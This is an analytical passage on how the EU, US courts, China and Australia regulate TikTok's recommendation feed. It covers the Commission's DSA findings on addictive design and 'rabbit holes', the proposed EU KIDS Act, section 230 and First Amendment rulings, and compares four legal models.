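A preliminary finding is closer to a formal accusation than to a verdict. The company can inspect the evidence and reply. The Commission can then drop the matter, accept binding promises, or decide that the company broke the law and fine it. In an earlier case, the Commission accepted a binding promise from TikTok in August 2024 to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. X received preliminary findings in July 2024 and was fined €120 million in December 2025, though not for its ranking.

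The February findings were about features that keep people on the app. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. The Commission thought the constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use. It accused TikTok of ignoring warning signs in its own risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

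The Commission also doubted that TikTok's safeguards worked, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time prompts and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. The American documents that OPB reported support the doubt about prompts, since a prompt barely reduced use in TikTok's own test. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

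In July the Commission turned to minors' accounts. *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026) reports that children aged 13 to 15 could easily switch their accounts from private to public, and that anyone on the internet could see the private accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds. The Commission feared that this exposed them to bullying and grooming. TikTok said it would review the findings and keep working with the Commission. This part of the case is about who can see a child's account and has little to do with how the feed ranks videos.

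### The rabbit-hole findings

The findings of 6 November deal with ranking directly. Officials cited by Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major social media service. They knew of no similar enforcement action elsewhere in the world.

Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". The officials argued that one such video might do no harm, but that hundreds or thousands on the same theme could damage someone's mental health. The Commission was therefore objecting to the sequence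 of videos, which only the feed produces and which moderators would miss if they judged each video separately.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* covers the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission thought it had failed to analyse them properly. According to the investigators, TikTok's methods for varying the feed were ineffective, since refreshing it helped only briefly and pressing "Not Interested" stopped working after a while.

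The Commission's finding about the button is partly consistent with the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the button worked at first but the topic sometimes returned once an account began watching it again. The button can therefore work in a short test but stop working for someone who watches a few sad videos the next evening. Outsiders can't yet check whether the Commission's accounts had also resumed watching, because the Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that companies can't prepare for them.

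The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. One official described the investigation as "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement.

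TikTok rejected the findings, saying that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, and that it gives users direct control over what they see. The company may still change the Commission's mind or offer changes to the platform. If it does neither, a fine could come in 2027. Outsiders cannot calculate the maximum fine because it depends on global revenue, which neither TikTok nor ByteDance publishes.

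The Commission has stronger evidence that the feed repeats themes than that the repetition makes people ill. Its experts can judge whether a series of videos looks dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, but their judgement doesn't measure how the videos affected the people who watched them. Under the Digital Services Act, a serious and foreseeable risk can be enough without proof of harm. The risk is plausible, TikTok had noticed part of it, and the company had once tested a safeguard against it by withholding the safeguard from some American users.

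Other companies may face the same argument, since the Commission is separately investigating rabbit-hole effects on Facebook and Instagram. The American government has called the EU's action against large technology companies censorship and threatened tariffs, which reflects a disagreement about whether an order to change a feed regulates a product or speech.

### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy), which would apply some of the same ideas to every large service at once. It builds on non-binding guidelines on protecting minors (European Commission, 2025). The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, called the guidelines the first regulatory framework to separate implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit input, such as choosing topics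 or answering surveys. The guidelines also recommended that users' feedback have a lasting effect on their feeds.

The proposed EU KIDS Act would make much of this compulsory for under-18s. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes four duties in Article 10 of the proposal. Recommender systems would have to give primary weight to preferences that minors state, and recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals would be off by default. The systems could not use personal data from outside the service or suggest content that puts minors at risk, including through repetition.

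Commission officials told journalists that their TikTok investigation had directly inspired the rule on engagement. Martin describes the rule as a ban on relying "solely" on engagement signals, which is looser than the text Rijo summarises. Under Martin's version, a company could comply by adding one survey answer to a score that still consists mostly of viewing time.

In the invented example of the kitchen accident and the Roman roads, the clip wins when viewing time keeps its original weight in the score. If the stricter version removed viewing time, the lecture would win by 2.3 to 0.56. The remaining score would come from predicted likes and comments, and it is not obvious whether these count as stated preferences. A like is deliberate, but it is also engagement, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, blamed likes as well as scrolling for leading TikTok users down rabbit holes.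 If the law counted likes as stated preferences, companies would have a reason to push young users to press the like button more often.

Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that Article 9, which deals with addictive design, would forbid social media and video services from operating in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and rewards that people lose if they don't come back.

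The proposal would also generally bar children under 13 from having accounts. Parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, capped at an hour a day, and teenagers could open their own from 15. The minimum age of 15 would apply to any service with at least one of five risky features, including a recommender system that uses profiling. Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that every large platform now has at least one of these features, so the limit would in effect cover them all.

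Dreyer, a media lawyer in Hamburg, thinks the shift from content to design is the more important change. Protecting young people from unsuitable media was long a matter for national governments, since it meant judging particular films or programmes, and countries differ in what they find unsuitable. The proposal regulates recommender systems, default settings and notifications, which work in much the same way whatever the videos are about. This lets the Commission rely on its powers over the EU's internal market. That legal basis depends on the idea that a feed's design can be harmful regardless of what the feed shows.

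The design rules would apply to every user unless the company had established that the person was an adult. An adult who refused an age check would get the feed meant for minors. Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the proposal would put services behind age gates and weaken everyone's privacy. This is a serious objection, because a rule that limits how much a company learns from watching behaviour would lead it to collect proof of age. Age checks that reveal only whether someone is over 18 would reduce the loss of privacy but not eliminate it.

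The EU KIDS Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*), and the European Commission has invited comments on the draft (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). The Commission has since proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that would bind companies.

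### Whether ranking is the company's speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to interfere with speech, including a newspaper's choice of what to print, so a company has a defence against regulation if its feed counts as speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of what its users post. This gives a company a defence against lawsuits if it can show that its feed is a way of publishing other people's posts.

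In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court took a position close to the sceptics' view that a feed follows its users. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, partly because their algorithms recommended the group's content. The justices unanimously rejected the claim that the companies had aided the attack. In their view, the algorithms matched users with material they were likely to want, whatever its content.

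In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court compared feeds to newspapers. Florida and Texas had passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, added that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, as in Facebook's news feed and YouTube's homepage. She wrote that a state could not force such a company to carry posts it would rather leave out just to improve the balance of opinion.

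Kagan's majority opinion in Moody did not deal with feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether an algorithm expresses anything if it only shows each person what it predicts they will like. Three other justices considered the discussion of feeds non-binding. Moody therefore strongly supports treating a company's content standards as speech, but gives much weaker support to treating predictions of viewing time that way.

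TikTok keeps some legal videos out of its feed because they don't suit a broad audience, which is a content standard in the sense of *Moody v. NetChoice*. The weight it gives to viewing time looks more like the case that Justice Kagan's opinion set aside, in which an algorithm responds only to how users behave. TikTok chose that weight, but a company that promotes whatever people watch may not be expressing a message about the videos.

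### Anderson v. TikTok and its critics

In August 2024, less than two months after Moody, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on that decision in ruling against TikTok. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued TikTok, saying that the For You feed had recommended a video of the challenge to her daughter. A lower court had dismissed the case under section 230.

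The appeals court revived the lawsuit. The judges reasoned that if a company's selection of videos is its own speech, then section 230 does not apply, because it covers only information that somebody else provides. They thought the question left open in Moody did not help TikTok, because TikTok's algorithm allegedly used factors such as a user's age as well as online behaviour. They also suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. The ruling let the mother try to prove her case but did not find TikTok liable.

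The decision puts companies in an awkward position. If they argue in one court that ranking is editorial judgement, a plaintiff in another can reply that they should be liable for it, as an editor would be. This reasoning is attractive but weak, because Moody was about the Constitution, and ranking can be a company's own expression under the Constitution and still be publication of other people's material under a statute. A newspaper's choice of letters to print is its own speech, but the letters are still other people's words, and section 230 was meant to protect online services that make choices of this kind.

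Most other courts have reached the opposite conclusion. In February 2025 a federal appeals court in Virginia rejected a claim by the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman. The court held that arranging and sorting posts is part of publishing them, so section 230 barred the claim. In July 2025 a New York appeals court dismissed claims against several companies over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. Most of the judges thought that section 230 protected the recommendations, and that the First Amendment would protect them instead if they were the companies' own speech.

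That last argument only partly weakens the dilemma for companies. Courts can hold speakers responsible for some speech, such as defamation, and a jury might see a difference between publishing a dangerous idea and sending a video of it to a ten-year-old.

In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring ByteDance to give up TikTok's American service. The Court assumed without deciding that the law affected speech, and accepted the government's concern about data collection as a sufficient reason for it. The ruling cleared the way for the American joint venture but left the legal status of feed ranking unsettled.

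### Feeds for minors and defective design

Several American states have tried to regulate feeds for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bans "addictive feeds" for under-18s without a parent's consent. It defines these mainly as feeds that use information about the user or the user's device to recommend or rank material, with exceptions for cases such as accounts the user has chosen to follow. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the ban takes effect 180 days after the rules are final.

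California passed a similar law in 2024, and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged it. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the rule on feeds as a whole. The judges held that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on how it works, so the group could not show that the law was invalid for every company it covered, but they blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. The ruling addressed a question that Moody had left open, and suggests that future cases may depend on technical evidence about ranking weights, which companies would rather keep secret.

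Plaintiffs have also argued that social media is a defective product. On this theory, a company can be liable for a harmful design even if users made the videos, just as a carmaker can be liable for a faulty brake even if the driver chose the road. This approach avoids the question of who is speaking, but a feed is harder to separate from its content than a brake is from the road.

In November 2023, a federal judge in California ruled in a large group of cases against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, considering the companies' features one by one. She let claims about weak parental controls and age checks continue, but held that section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and about algorithms that promote addictive use. Plaintiffs therefore could not challenge these feeds and algorithms, the part of the service most like an institution, as defects.

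In March 2026 a state court jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The verdict doesn't establish that feeds cause addiction in general, because the jury was considering one person's case and heard about many features together.

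TikTok also settled a case in Alabama in 2026. Commission officials told Martin and other journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own findings. Settlements can change a service faster than trials, but they bind only the parties and don't decide whether the feed is speech, a product or something else.

### China and Australia

China adopted national rules on recommendation algorithms earlier than most countries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies, and they have applied since 1 March 2022. They cover Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, where TikTok does not operate.

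Some of the rules resemble European ones. Companies must tell users that they use algorithmic recommendation and publish its basic principles. They must let users turn it off or choose an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics, and let them select or delete the labels that the system uses to target them. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

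Other rules help the state control information. Companies must promote "mainstream values" and display approved material prominently in places such as homepages and trending lists. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm with the authorities within ten working days of launching. Fines under the rules themselves are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is tiny by European standards, but Chinese companies also have reason to obey because the regulator can suspend their services.

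The authorities have kept up pressure since the rules took effect, including a campaign from November 2024 to February 2025 against problems such as feeds that show people only one kind of content. Douyin opened its website on recommendation principles in March 2025, and the timing suggests that the campaign was one reason. The website gave the public more information about the system but didn't let users challenge what the state asks companies to promote.

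Australia has mainly acted by setting an age limit for accounts. Since December 2025, companies including TikTok have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Under-16s can still watch some videos without logging in, so the law does more to limit the personal data that feeds learn from than to limit the videos young people can watch. A further Australian proposal would let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. Its effect would depend largely on how easy the setting was to find and whether the app remembered it.

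### Which legal model fits which view

The laws and rulings fall into four models, which differ in what somebody has to prove.

| Model | Main example | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| A risk to manage | Digital Services Act | The company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it |
| The company's speech | Moody v. NetChoice | The government is interfering with the company's expressive choices |
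| A defective product | Los Angeles trial | Careless design harmed the person suing |
| An instrument under state supervision | China's 2022 rules | The company broke an official requirement |

The European model best fits the view that recommendation algorithms are institutions. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida emphasise collective consequences, and the Digital Services Act requires companies to examine effects on elections, public health and children as a group. The annual assessments also suit a system that keeps changing. The KIDS Act would go further by setting the same limits for every service that ranks in this way, which makes sense if the institution is the shared practice and not one company's feed. But the law holds the company responsible throughout, so someone who thinks the feed is only the company's tool can support it too.

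Treating a feed as speech and treating it as a defectively designed product both fit the view that companies govern through feeds. The company is an author in the first model and a manufacturer in the second, but in both it made a choice that it can defend or be held responsible for. The speech model better fits content standards and cases such as heating, in which staff chose videos by hand. The product model better fits viewing-time weights and autoplay, where the company may not care which video comes next as long as the viewer stays.

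China's model also treats a feed as a tool, but one whose weights the company sets to serve values the state chooses. A feed that promotes approved material on official orders is easier to see as an instrument of government than as an institution that developed among its users, although creators may still build lasting practices around it.

The Chinese right to select and delete labels is the most direct answer to Farrell and Fourcade's complaint that machine learning sorts people into categories they can't see. It is an uncomfortable example, because the same rules let the state see into the system in ways users can't. The right may also achieve little if a recommender represents each viewer as a long list of unlabelled numbers. The Commission instead demands that TikTok rank by viewers' stated wishes, which depends on people knowing what they want to see.

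No current model relies entirely on the sceptics' view that feeds mostly follow what people want, though the Supreme Court's description of algorithms in Taamneh comes close. The view helps companies defend themselves in lawsuits over harm, because a feed that only matches people with what they seek looks less like the cause. It helps them much less when they challenge a law, because the Court in Moody protected the expression of a company's own standards and did not decide the case of a feed that has none. A company that convinces judges its feed only reflects what users want may therefore have more trouble showing that the feed is speech.
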